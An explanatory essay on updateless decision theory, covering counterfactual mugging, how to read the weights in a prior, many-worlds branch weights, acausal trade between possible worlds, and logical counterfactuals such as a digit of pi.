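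In a comment on *SUDT*, Dai was less sure that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT doesn't seem to allow for ordinary selfishness. Two copies of a UDT agent have the same utility function, so both care equally about the first copy, whereas two copies of a typical selfish human would each favour themselves.

*Where do selfish values come from?* lists three ways to design a selfish agent. It could value only its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Dai points out that an agent of the first or third design refuses to pay the predictor and would want to rewrite itself. Suppose such an agent is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself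 and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to give the other 2 units, but once the copy exists, it takes the 1 unit for itself.

The second design avoids this but doesn't fit humans, who aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. People could freeze their current selfish values, or they could decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake and undo the changes. Anyone who undid all of them would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't say which course is right.

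Dai has also considered an intermediate position, in which an agent cares somewhat about worlds where it doesn't exist, but less than about its own. Let a dollar in such a world be worth w times a dollar in the agent's own. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, the agent pays if w is greater than the payment divided by the prize. For Nesov's $100 and $10,000, w only has to be above 0.01, so even slight concern for the other world is enough. If the prize is $101, as in Dai's example, w has to be above 0.99, so an agent that values the other world's dollars even 1% less than its own refuses. With $1 and $5, the threshold is 0.2. An agent that might be a simulation has the same threshold. If it values the original's dollars at w each when it is the simulation, agreeing is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5w, which is positive when w is above 0.2.

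## Setting the weights on worlds

In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, an agent is indifferent between paying and refusing if it values a dollar in the heads world as much as a cent in its own world. An agent that values all dollars equally but thinks the coin had only a 1 in 101 chance of landing heads is also indifferent. The first agent's unusual values have the same effect on the decision as the second agent's unusual belief, so it isn't obvious what the weights in a policy calculation measure.

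### Dai's four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai lists four things the weight on a possible world could measure, and finds a problem with each:

| What the weight measures | Which worlds are real | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that this world is the real one | Only one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we know nothing about how it came to be that one. Most possible worlds are also lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. |
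| The chance that I am in this world | All of them | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour one world over another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| How real this world is | All of them, some more than others | The degrees of reality seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about what determines them. |
| How much I care about this world | All of them | This is arbitrary too, though perhaps values are allowed to be. It also adds another hard problem to the ones we already have about values. |

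In a model where possible worlds are mutually exclusive, a world's weight is naturally the probability that it is the real one or that the agent is in it. When worlds coexist, every world counts, so the weight is more naturally how real the world is (some people call this "reality fluid") or how much the agent cares about it.

The weights can't all be equal because there may be infinitely many worlds, such as one for every whole number. Equal positive weights would then add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Some worlds therefore need more weight than others before the agent has seen anything that could favour them.

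Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four readings, because the prior should describe total ignorance but any particular set of weights contains some information. One well-known candidate for the prior is the universal distribution. *Summary of UDASSA*, which describes a theory of the multiverse, defines a pattern's weight under this distribution as the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer, would output it when given a random program. This favours patterns that short programs can produce. But different universal machines give different weights. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that on some convoluted machine, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room would be a very short program. The choice of machine would stop mattering with unlimited evidence, which nobody has.

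Someone might answer that people are never totally ignorant, because evolution has built useful information into their genes. Dai replies that we can trust this information only if evolution works something like updating, in which case evolution also needs a prior.

Dai leans towards the caring reading because it tolerates arbitrary weights best. This is a reason to prefer the reading if values need less justification than beliefs, but it doesn't determine which weights to use. The reading also fits UDT, which keeps its weights fixed and treats ordinary updating as an approximation that usually works.

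### Why choices can't separate belief from care

When preferences are separable, each world contributes its weight multiplied by its utility, and only this product affects the choice. Doubling a world's weight and halving all the utilities in it changes nothing. For example, take the version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent starts with $100, and make this change to the heads world. The weights are now 1 and 1/2, which become 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling:

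| | Original weights and utilities | Heads weight doubled, heads utilities halved |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1/2 × 10,100 + 1/2 × 0 = 5,050 | 2/3 × 5,050 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 3,367 |
| Refuse | 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 100 = 100 | 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 100 ≈ 67 |

Both totals are two-thirds of what they were, so the ranking is the same. An agent that thinks the coin is fair and values all dollars equally will therefore make the same choices as one that thinks heads is twice as likely as tails but values dollars half as much in the heads world.

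A theorem of Savage's seems to contradict this. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008), it shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, only one set of probabilities represents them. But Savage's utility function depends only on the consequence, so getting wet has to be equally bad in every state of the world. If the utility of a consequence can vary from state to state, the agent's choices fix only the products of probability and utility.

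The difficulty also arises in ordinary betting. Matolcsi considers someone who is indifferent between getting $1 if there is no hyperinflation and getting $10 if there is. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they must give hyperinflation a probability of 1/11. If a dollar is worth only a tenth as much during hyperinflation, the probability must be 1/2.

Matolcsi therefore looks for a prize whose value doesn't depend on what happens, and settles on a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. This works for hyperinflation, but not for every question. If the bet is about whether we live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If it is about how many alien civilizations exist, another happy planet may be worth less in a universe that already has plenty.

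Even a perfect prize wouldn't reveal whether the weights are beliefs or degrees of care. One agent may think that exactly one of two worlds is real and that they are equally likely. Another may think that both are real and care about them equally. If they have the same utilities, they do the same sum and choose the same policy. So behaviour alone can't separate the two readings when preferences are separable. (When they aren't, the value of a policy isn't a weighted sum over the worlds in the first place.)

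When a reader asked why anyone needs an interpretation if it makes no difference to what people do, Dai answered that different interpretations suggest different ways to look for the right prior. If the weights are values, for instance, moral arguments are relevant to choosing them.

"Care" can mislead here because people also use it for utility. A reader of Dai's post objected that caring about living until tomorrow doesn't mean giving no weight to worlds where you die, since you would then be indifferent to stepping in front of a bus. That is correct, but caring about living is a matter of utility. A world's weight measures how much the events in it count. People who look out for buses give weight to the worlds where a bus would hit them.

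### Caring only about lucky worlds

A reader objected to Dai that if weights express only how much one cares about each world, nothing seems to forbid caring only about worlds where one's wishes come true. A creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste, the reader said. The usual prior favours simple worlds, in which all sorts of horrible things can happen to people, and the reader asked why one shouldn't switch to a "wishful thinking" prior.

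Dai replied that people don't do this because it isn't the prior they actually have. They also care about worlds where things go badly, and want to make those worlds better. For the same reason, they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. Dai then asked whether the reader, given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, they must already care more about simple worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point.

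Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning $1 million. By the usual weights, buying it loses 90 cents on average. Someone who gives the winning worlds a total weight above one in a million should buy it, and will be $1 poorer in nearly all the worlds that other people care about.

Most wishful caring would have less effect than this. Suppose someone puts 99% of their weight on worlds where everything turns out well whatever they do, and 1% on ordinary worlds. The lucky worlds add the same amount to the value of every policy, so the ordinary worlds determine which policy is best. This person still buys insurance and watches for buses. The reader had also asked why anyone should worry about worlds that are hard to improve when there are infinitely many others where they win by default. They should because only the worlds they can improve affect what they should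 do. Wishful caring changes decisions only when the luck depends on doing something, such as buying the ticket.

Dai's reply shows that few people have wishful weights, but not that having them would be a mistake. The belief readings have nearly the same problem, since the rules of probability also allow a prior that favours lottery wins. However, if only one world is real, someone with that prior is relying on a claim about which world it is, and that claim can be false. The caring reading involves no such claim, so people who think that wishful thinkers are mistaken about the world have a good reason to reject that reading.

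### Branches that all exist

Physicists and philosophers have had a similar argument about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. After someone measures a particle's spin, one branch has the result "up" and another has "down", each with its own successor of the observer. The theory gives each branch a number called an amplitude. In textbook quantum mechanics, the Born rule says that the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. But if both results are certain to happen, it is hard to see what this number could be the probability of.

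Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that an observer who understands all this has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down". Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, defends several kinds of uncertainty. In one, the observer keeps her eyes closed during the measurement. Afterwards there are two observers, and neither knows which branch she is in. Greaves accepts this uncertainty but thinks that decisions made before the measurement don't need it, because an agent can weigh its many actual successors as it would otherwise weigh many possible ones.

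For example, someone who hates olives has to decide before a measurement whether to sign a form. If they sign, their successor who sees "up" has to eat olives, and the one who sees "down" gets chocolate. If they don't sign, neither eats anything. Suppose they like the chocolate as much as they dislike the olives. Then they should sign if they care more about the "down" successor. Greaves holds that they should care about each successor in proportion to its squared amplitude.

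David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that any rational agent must use these weights. The proof starts from branches with equal amplitudes, which get equal weights. Suppose "up" has a squared amplitude of 2/3 and "down" has 1/3. The experimenter can link the particle to a second system so that the "up" branch divides into two, each with a squared amplitude of 1/3. The three branches then get equal weights, which gives "up" a total of 2/3. The proof also relies on an assumption Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality, which is that the agent doesn't care how the experimenter carries out the measurement. "Up" must therefore also get 2/3 when there is no second system.

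An agent that cares equally about every branch would reject that last step. It would give "up" a weight of 2/3 when there are three branches but 1/2 when there are two. Greaves replies that branches have no definite number, since the count depends on how finely one divides them. Even so, Greaves thinks Measurement Neutrality lacks a good justification if the agent isn't uncertain, and accepts the Born weights as a basic principle of rational care. Saunders rates the proof more highly, and says no one-world theory has achieved anything comparable in linking physical chance to rational belief.

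Price objects that rationality can't require these weights. In Price's main example, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg at Bondi Beach. The swimmer could reasonably agree to let surgeons replace the leg at a small risk to the other one. But suppose the surgeons do this by copying the swimmer's whole body and taking a leg from the copy, who wakes up legless in another ward. The swimmer now has much more reason to hesitate, and learning that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight doesn't seem to help.

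Price traces the difference to what we believe exists. We discount an unlikely bad result because we are confident nobody will suffer it, but in the many-worlds case somebody does, however low the weight of their branch. Greaves suggests saying there is less of the successors in low-weight branches, but Price doesn't see why that should matter morally. Price also notes that an agent could care about how fairly benefits are spread across branches, in which case its preferences may not be separable.

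Price's point about existence also applies when UDT's weights are read as how much an agent cares about each world. If complicated worlds are as real as simple ones, it is unclear why the people in them should count for less. Dai can answer only that we do care less about them. That may be enough for Dai, who presents the weights as values, but it doesn't prove that every rational agent must have those weights.

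The many-worlds case is still easier than UDT's in one respect, because physics supplies the weights. Saunders says that everyone who takes the interpretation seriously accepts the squared amplitudes as branch weights, even if they disagree about whether to call them chances. Experimenters can estimate the weights by repeating a measurement many times, since the branches where the observed frequencies are far from the weights have a tiny total weight.

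UDT's prior covers worlds with different laws of physics, and no experiment measures how much weight each should get. One reader of Dai's post had never seen anyone try to explain how to weight quantum worlds against non-quantum ones. The weights in counterfactual mugging don't come from physics either. Nesov specified a coin that lands the same way in almost every branch, so the even odds have to come from the agent's prior.

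### Matolcsi's weighted distributions

Matolcsi thinks probabilities work well for questions about rain or hyperinflation, but not for questions like whether we live in a simulation. For those, Matolcsi would rather ask which action leads to a better world. The last post in the sequence, Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), proposes a replacement called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care.

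The agent starts with several distributions, each of which spreads weight differently over worlds and moments. Each distribution also has a weight, which caps how much value the agent can get from it. If a distribution over all of space and time has a weight of 2%, then filling the universe with joy achieves 2% of what the agent wants. Discovering a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise this to 200%. The caps also block Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Matolcsi gives the possibility that an existing religion is true about 1 part in 10,000 of the total influence on decisions, and the promise of infinite rewards can't increase that share.

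Scott Garrabrant proposed caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. Matolcsi gives distributions of this kind only about 0.1% of the total weight. Most of the rest goes to what Matolcsi calls "mystical" distributions. One of them ranks worlds by how dramatic they are and gives 1/2 of its weight to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on.

Matolcsi ends up acting much like anyone else, even though this sounds like an invitation to wishful caring. The world around us seems to follow simple laws, so what we do here directly affects simple worlds. It could affect the most dramatic world only through some strange connection, such as a god there who takes an interest in people raised among simple laws. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then cuts it to a quarter because they are so contrived. The mystical distributions then contribute 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25,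 or about 0.00025, to the agent's influence, against 0.001 from the simple worlds, which makes their share 20% of the total. Further adjustments, mainly for not knowing what would help in such worlds, reduce that share to 1%.

When a reader asked what kind of update this could be without probabilities, Matolcsi described a policy of getting a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not getting one otherwise. The policy does well in both kinds of world, and "updating" means following the part that fits what you have seen, which is how an updateless agent uses observations.

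Matolcsi admits that the numbers are made up, and worries about being able to adjust the weights until they give whatever answer seemed right beforehand. The method works well for worlds that would look different from ours, but not for a world that looks exactly like ours until the reader's lottery ticket wins tomorrow. Only a low initial weight can keep that world from affecting the decision, so Matolcsi still needs something like Dai's reply.

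Some readers disputed the word "caring". One commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* said that they expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they find the norms behind induction intuitive, not because they care more about worlds where it rises. The norms and the caring may both lack an objective basis without being the same thing. Another reader thought UDT had shown that probabilities measure caring. Matolcsi wasn't sure that this follows from UDT, and had considered UDT and the claim about probabilities separate issues.

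### Counterfactual mugging under each reading

They seem separate, because none of the four readings changes what an updateless agent does in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails have equal weights and every dollar is worth the same, paying comes out $4,950 ahead, whether the weights are chances, degrees of reality or degrees of care.

The readings affect how natural it is to keep the same weights after seeing tails. If only one world is real, the agent now knows that the heads world isn't real, so it needs another reason to keep giving heads a weight of 1/2. If the weight was the chance of being in the heads world, the agent now knows that it isn't there, but the people there still exist and it may still care about them. If the weight was a degree of reality, seeing tails doesn't make the heads world any less real. If the weight was how much the agent cares about the heads world, seeing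 tails doesn't by itself give it a reason to care less, though one of Dai's designs for a selfish agent would stop caring at this point.

A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked about an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the heads worlds. The altruist is now almost certain that the coin landed tails in their own world, and the reader asked what that near-certainty measures, if not care. One suggestion in the thread was that a probability also reflects how much someone thinks they can influence a world. That works for ordinary coins, because someone who sees tails can no longer affect the heads worlds. In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent can be certain that it is in the tails world and still affect the heads world through the predictor's forecast. It therefore needs both a belief about which world it is in and a weight for each world.

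The readings also differ on whether an agent makes a mistake if it refuses because it gives the heads world very little weight. On the belief readings, the agent is wrong about the coin, but on the caring reading, it can know that the coin is fair and still refuse.

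## Deciding whether agents in different worlds can trade

In counterfactual mugging, an agent gives up $100 on tails so that a predictor will pay it on heads. Nesov thought that agents with different values could make similar bargains without a predictor. In a comment under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, he wrote that "possible worlds can trade with each other". An agent in one world would serve the values of an agent in another, and vice versa, even though nothing passes between them and only one of them ever exists.

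Dai had argued that the Independence axiom fails under indexical uncertainty. Nesov replied that it fails under any kind of uncertainty, and that treating possible worlds as independent is an approximation that will get worse as minds become better at studying worlds that didn't happen. Places within one world can affect each other through ordinary physics, but possible worlds can do so only through a mind in one that works out what would happen in the other.

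### A prisoner's dilemma across two worlds

In Nesov's example, history forks, with equal chances that agent A or agent B develops. Nesov leaves the amounts as symbols, but suppose that whichever agent exists can make either 6 units of what it values or 10 units of what the other values. Before the fork, the agents can expect these amounts, with A's first:

| | B serves itself | B helps A |
|---|---|---|
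| A serves itself | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |
| A helps B | 0, 8 | 5, 5 |

Each agent expects 0.5 × 6 = 3 units if both serve themselves and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if both help. An agent that serves itself while the other helps expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and the helper gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, with B's choice held fixed, A expects 3 more by serving itself, but both agents do better if both help than if neither does.

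This dilemma is harsher than the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which a prisoner who cooperates can hope for a shorter sentence. If the fork produces A and A helps B, A's world contains 10 units of something A doesn't want, and the 10 units B would have made for A don't exist because B's world never happened.

Each agent's preferences pass the test for separability, because 8 + 0 = 5 + 3. The worlds are linked by an agreement, the last of the four links listed earlier, and not by what either agent wants. The example doesn't break the Independence axiom either. Nesov argues for the trade by comparing expected utilities from before the fork, where preferring 5 to 3 is an ordinary choice between gambles. Judging each world alone doesn't work here, because in A's world, making 6 units of what A wants looks better than making none.

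### What each agent must know and care about

The trade needs three things:

- Each agent can work out that the other would have existed, and what it would have done.
- Each agent's help depends on the other's policy.
- Each agent values what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist.

*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* describes a case where an agent can fairly easily learn about an agent in another possible world. Alice has files for two AIs on her computer. One shares human values and the other wants only paperclips, but their decision procedures are identical. She tosses a coin to decide which to start, and starts the friendly one. Years later, the friendly AI learns about the coin toss and its rival, so it knows that the paperclip maximizer could have existed and would have reasoned exactly as the friendly AI does. It would have much less evidence about most other agents that might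 have existed.

The help has to be conditional because A gains nothing by helping a partner whose choice doesn't depend on A's policy. If B would help anyway, A expects 8 by serving itself and 5 by helping. If B would never help, A expects 3 by serving itself and 0 by helping. Suppose B helps with probability p if A's policy is to help, and with probability r if it isn't. Helping is then worth 5p to A, and serving itself is worth 3 + 5r, so A should help only if p exceeds r by more than 0.6.

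Some readers of the 2009 thread had trouble with the idea of valuing a world one isn't in. One argued that what B makes for A is useless to A, because A isn't there to use it. Nesov answered that utility measures how well things have gone by an agent's own standards, so it has no location and nobody has to receive it. A might not care about worlds that don't contain it, but then B couldn't produce anything A values. Nesov doubted that people are like this, since hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in exchange for the eternal torture of everyone else after their death. The reader, who had confused the act that produces the utility with the utility itself, then conceded.

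Suppose A values a unit in B's world at w times a unit in its own. Even if B is perfectly reliable, A should help only if 5w is more than 3, so w must be above 0.6. If A has doubts about B, w must be higher still, because the general condition is that w(p − r) is above 0.6. In counterfactual mugging, w only had to be above 0.01, because the prize was a hundred times the payment.

### Badly described states and missing mechanisms

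A critic in the thread rejected the whole idea. The critic said that in the standard model, an agent is in one world state and has a set of possible future states, each with a probability. If those futures seem to interact, the critic argued, someone has described them wrongly, and anyone who blames the model should produce a case that another model handles better.

The critic is right that better descriptions of the states fix the standard model. As in counterfactual mugging, a state can't depend on what the agent does, so "B exists and helps agents that would have helped it" is suitable, but "B exists and helps A" is not. The fixed model doesn't support the critic's conclusion that worlds can't trade, however. Helping is still worth 5 in that model, and serving oneself is worth 3. The critic can refuse to help because the fork is now in the past, but that is the old dispute about updating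 and doesn't depend on how the states are described.

The critic also asked how the cooperation would come about, which is harder to answer. Two agents in two possible worlds seemed to the critic no different from two prisoners in two cells, so a mechanism that works for the agents should also work for the prisoners, and Nesov hadn't supplied one. Everyone knows that rational agents would do better by cooperating, the critic wrote, "but that doesn't make it happen". Nesov had said only that both agents need the predictor's ability to tell whether the other will keep to the deal.

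Programs that can read each other's code have such a mechanism. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) analyses a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates only if it finds one. A program gains nothing by defecting against FairBot. If the proof system is consistent, it contains no proof that the defector cooperates, so FairBot defects too. With Nesov's payoffs, the defector gets 3 when it could have had 5.

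Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So, by the theorem, the statement does have a proof, and they cooperate. *Acausal normalcy* recommends arguments of this kind over simulations, because an agent that simulates a partner that is simulating it may never finish.

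This is a good answer for prisoners who have swapped source code, but for possible worlds it works only if A can get B's code, or a proof about it, without meeting B. Alice's AI could perhaps do this if she kept the other file. An agent that only suspects that something with other values could have existed has no code to prove theorems about.

Being updateless doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trade with agents in other worlds. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* treats acausal trade, meaning trade without causal contact, as coordination, in which agents in different places or possibilities carry out their parts of a shared policy. A single agent is already mostly coordinated with itself at other times and in other possibilities, and choosing policies updatelessly is the best way to exploit this. But it doesn't create coordination between agents that had never thought about each other.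 An agent can therefore follow UDT and pay in counterfactual mugging, yet have no reason to help B.

### Insurance against never existing

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, objects to the trade even when the partner is reliable. If a predictor tells you there was an even chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have been born in your place, Armstrong sees no profit for you in serving those values now. An agent that expects muggings can prepare by rewriting itself early, Armstrong argues, but no agent can rewrite itself before it exists.

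Armstrong allows some exceptions. You might be a simulation that someone is running before deciding whom to create, in which case agreeing could benefit you. A large network of agents might reward those who keep to such deals. Or the worlds without you might be real, and you might care about them. Armstrong regards that last case as ordinary acausal trade, because there is no philosophical difference between another world and a part of this world that is causally cut off from us.

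The argument is convincing for an agent that asks what it can gain from here on. It doesn't apply to an agent that was updateless from its first moment, because that agent compares 5 with 3 under its prior and never asks that question. Armstrong replies that people aren't idealized agents of that kind, so neither they nor the agents they build have to honour the deal. Someone who models the worlds as coexisting can accept nearly all of this and still trade, since the other world has always counted for them. Someone with an exclusive model needs a further reason to be updateless about their own existence, which is hard to accept for a person already reluctant to pay on tails.

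### One compromise for everyone

Dai thought that Nesov's claim had "fairly radical implications". Two agents in the same world who know each other's source code could both adopt the same compromise between their preferences, which amounts to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies to an agent and a counterfactual agent in another possible world if they have identified each other. By repeating this step, or by making one enormous deal, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in all possible worlds would end up with the same preferences. Dai added that these preferences might not take the form of expected utility maximization.

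Nesov agreed that this follows but didn't think anyone's preferences have to change. Three cooperating agents can be described equally well as two agents, one of which is a merger of two, or as a single merged agent. On this view, the compromise describes how the agents act together, and A can keep its own preferences.

owencb (2015), in *Counterfactual trade*, speculates that something similar could lie behind ordinary morality. Treating others as you would like them to treat you is roughly what you would agree to with the person who would hold power over you if your positions were reversed. It is easier to imagine swapping places with a neighbour than with someone from a distant community, which might explain why people feel less obligation to strangers. If people traded with enough counterfactual partners, their interests might converge on an average. This average would favour agents with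 more power, and those unwilling to trade would count only if some trading partner cared about them.

#### Who gets how much

Dai asked for a rule that takes the agents and their probabilities, preferences and resources, and produces the compromise. Agents that can't talk to each other would also have to pick the same rule. Nesov's only firm requirement was that the overall deal improve on whatever any smaller group could arrange among themselves.

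Dai recognized this as close to the core, a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve when agreements are binding. The core is the set of outcomes that no player or group can improve on by acting for itself. In Nesov's example, either agent can secure 3 alone, so the core excludes any deal that gives one of them less. It includes the deal where both help and get 5 each, but also one where B helps fully while A spends only 60% of its resources on helping, which gives A an expected 6.2 and B an expected 3. So the core rules out some deals but doesn't single one out. It also assumes that agents keep their agreements, without providing the mechanism that the critic asked for.

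An agent that is more likely to exist has more bargaining power, so it can get better terms. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of existing. If both agents serve themselves, A expects 4.8 and B expects 1.2. If each spends all its resources on the other's goods, A expects only 2, so it won't agree. But if B does this and A spends only a share s of its resources on B's goods, A expects 6.8 − 4.8s and B expects 8s. Both gain if s is between 0.15 and about 0.42, so A gives up less than half of its resources in exchange for all of B's.

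Nesov drew the hopeful conclusion that a paperclip maximizer that had wiped out humanity might notice that people could have built a friendly AI instead, and set aside part of the future for them in proportion to how likely that was. Another commenter was suspicious, because there are vastly many possible sets of values, and ones as complicated as ours would get hardly any weight. Nesov replied that the weights depend on how likely it was that someone would launch an AI with those values, and that a friendly one had a fair chance. Someone else asked how anyone could calculate such probabilities. An AI that looked further back could also consider that humanity might never have evolved, and then other possible values would swamp ours again. Nesov answered that an agent doesn't care about counterfactual preferences as such, only about agents that would help it in return. Information about remote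 alternatives might be too scrambled to act on, so most of them would average out to nothing specific, whereas agents that share a recent history could identify each other. That defence seems sensible, but it means that agents would trade mainly with others that had nearly existed, which is a much smaller compromise than Dai's universal one.

Agents also have to decide when to fix the terms. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals, although the weights will probably look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they could have the AI work out the weights later. Waiting brings better information, but it can make a deal impossible. After the fork in Nesov's example, the agent that exists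 controls everything and has nobody to bargain with. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which rival powers make no agreements before advanced AI arrives. Once one of them pulls ahead, it's too late to negotiate, and the losers get nothing. But these rivals all exist beforehand, so they can sign a contract in advance.

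Nesov later backed away from parts of the 2009 account. When a reader asked whether "cooperation" was a misleading word for agents that never interact and whose algorithms merely turn out to be related, Nesov agreed that a better description would be a morally relevant acausal interaction in which the agents "work on their own goals". Nesov also rejected the earlier treatment of preference as a "magical substance inherent in parts of things". This criticism seems to be aimed at the 2009 suggestion to find the fair compromise by dividing every agent into elementary preferences, each weighted by how much of the world it controls. The two-agent example doesn't depend on that suggestion.

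### Trade with distant agents that exist

A reader of *Counterfactual trade* asked how anyone could trade with a figment of their imagination. owencb answered that the partners might exist elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that imagining a counterfactual partner might be a convenient way to decide how to treat other real people. Both answers replace the nonexistent partner with real agents.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from agents that exist. Modern physics suggests that the universe, or a multiverse, is very large, so it probably contains many civilizations that we can never contact. Some of their inhabitants will reason about cooperation much as we do. Taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account. The argument builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which says that one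 should cooperate with a sufficiently similar player because both will probably make the same choice.

Nesov's example becomes this kind of problem if A and B both exist in distant parts of one universe. Each agent then gets 6 if both serve themselves and 10 if both help, and an agent that serves itself while the other helps gets 16. These amounts are double the earlier ones because no coin is involved, but the threshold is the same. A should help if its decision to help raises the probability that B helps by more than 0.6.

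The distant agents are all part of a single possible world, so cooperating doesn't require any of them to care about a world that didn't happen. An agent can update on everything it has seen, including its own existence, and still cooperate, because nothing it has seen rules out the other agents' existence. But it has to care about what happens in places it can never reach, and it has to either treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices or recognize a logical dependence between them. A causal decision theorist would do neither, so it would pursue only its own goals.

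Oesterheld's cooperation also requires less of each partner. *Invitation to comment on a draft* explains that an agent X may have reason to help Y even if it is certain that Y can't help X. By helping Y, X makes it more likely that other agents in a similar position will help those who can't repay them, and X may be one of the beneficiaries. No one has to check whether X helped, just as someone playing against their own copy only needs to know that the copy reasons the same way they do. Nesov's two agents have no third parties who might help them, so each needs to know that the other's help depends on its own.

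Later work has made the idea more precise. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats it as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure about each other's values and circumstances, and studies how they might select a compromise. So Dai's problem of fixing the terms arises here too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an "embedded equilibrium", a counterpart of the Nash equilibrium for agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such agents can cooperate where agents that ignore the similarity would defect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research on distant cooperation, lists papers up to 2025 in its *Overview* but no longer counts the subject among its priorities.

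*Universes can specialize* argues that when universes cooperate this way, each should make whatever it has a comparative advantage in. Suppose A's universe can make 12 units of what A values or 10 of what B values, while B's can make 10 units of what A values or 2 of what B values. Without cooperating, A gets 12 and B gets 2. If B's universe makes only what A values, and A's universe splits its resources equally between the two, A gets 6 + 10 = 16 and B gets 5. A's universe should make some of what B values, even though it is better at making what A values, because B's universe is so bad at making what B values.

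The post leaves open whether "trade" is the right word. It suggests that everyone might instead adopt one combined utility function, much as Dai had inferred, and that comparative advantage may then matter less. If all civilizations converge on the same values, they have nothing to trade.

One commenter couldn't see how anyone benefits from goods that stay in another universe, and the author agreed that the argument depends on caring about those goods. Another objected that nothing we do can change what other universes produce, so making goods for them only lowers our own total. The author replied that, as in Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, which determines both what it does and what good predictors expect it to do. The commenter is treating the other universes' output as fixed, as a two-boxer treats the contents of the opaque box, so the disagreement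 has little to do with how many universes there are.

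## Handling worlds that logic rules out

Every world considered so far was possible. The coin could have landed heads, and history could have produced Nesov's other agent. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 only if the agent would have paid the $100 had it been even.

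An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely. The expected value is then the same as for a coin, and paying comes out $4,950 ahead. But the agent can also calculate the digit, which is 8. This shows that the odd case was never possible, whereas seeing a coin land tails shows only that heads didn't happen. Before the calculation, the agent was logically uncertain, meaning that the answer followed from what it already knew but it hadn't yet worked it out.

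### What goes wrong in the sum

To score a policy, the agent needs an outcome for each world. If ordinary arithmetic still holds in a world where the 10,000th digit is 7, it implies that the digit is also 8, so 7 = 8. Subtracting 7 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 0 = 10,000. Whether the agent pays or refuses, it then receives both $10,000 and nothing. Neither policy has a definite outcome, because anything follows from a contradiction.

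The weights given to these worlds are also a problem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A true statement about pi follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Its prior therefore gives the odd world no weight. An agent with this prior and $100 expects to end up with $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses, so it refuses even though it hasn't updated on anything. An updateless agent pays only if its prior leaves some mathematical facts uncertain.

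Nesov wants readers to give up the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth could not have been false. In Nesov's view, "could" describes what an agent has yet to find out in both cases. That seems right about how the two cases feel before the agent learns the answer. But a different starting state of the universe would have made even Nesov's deterministic coin land heads, while no starting state would change a digit of pi.

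### Treating the digit as a coin

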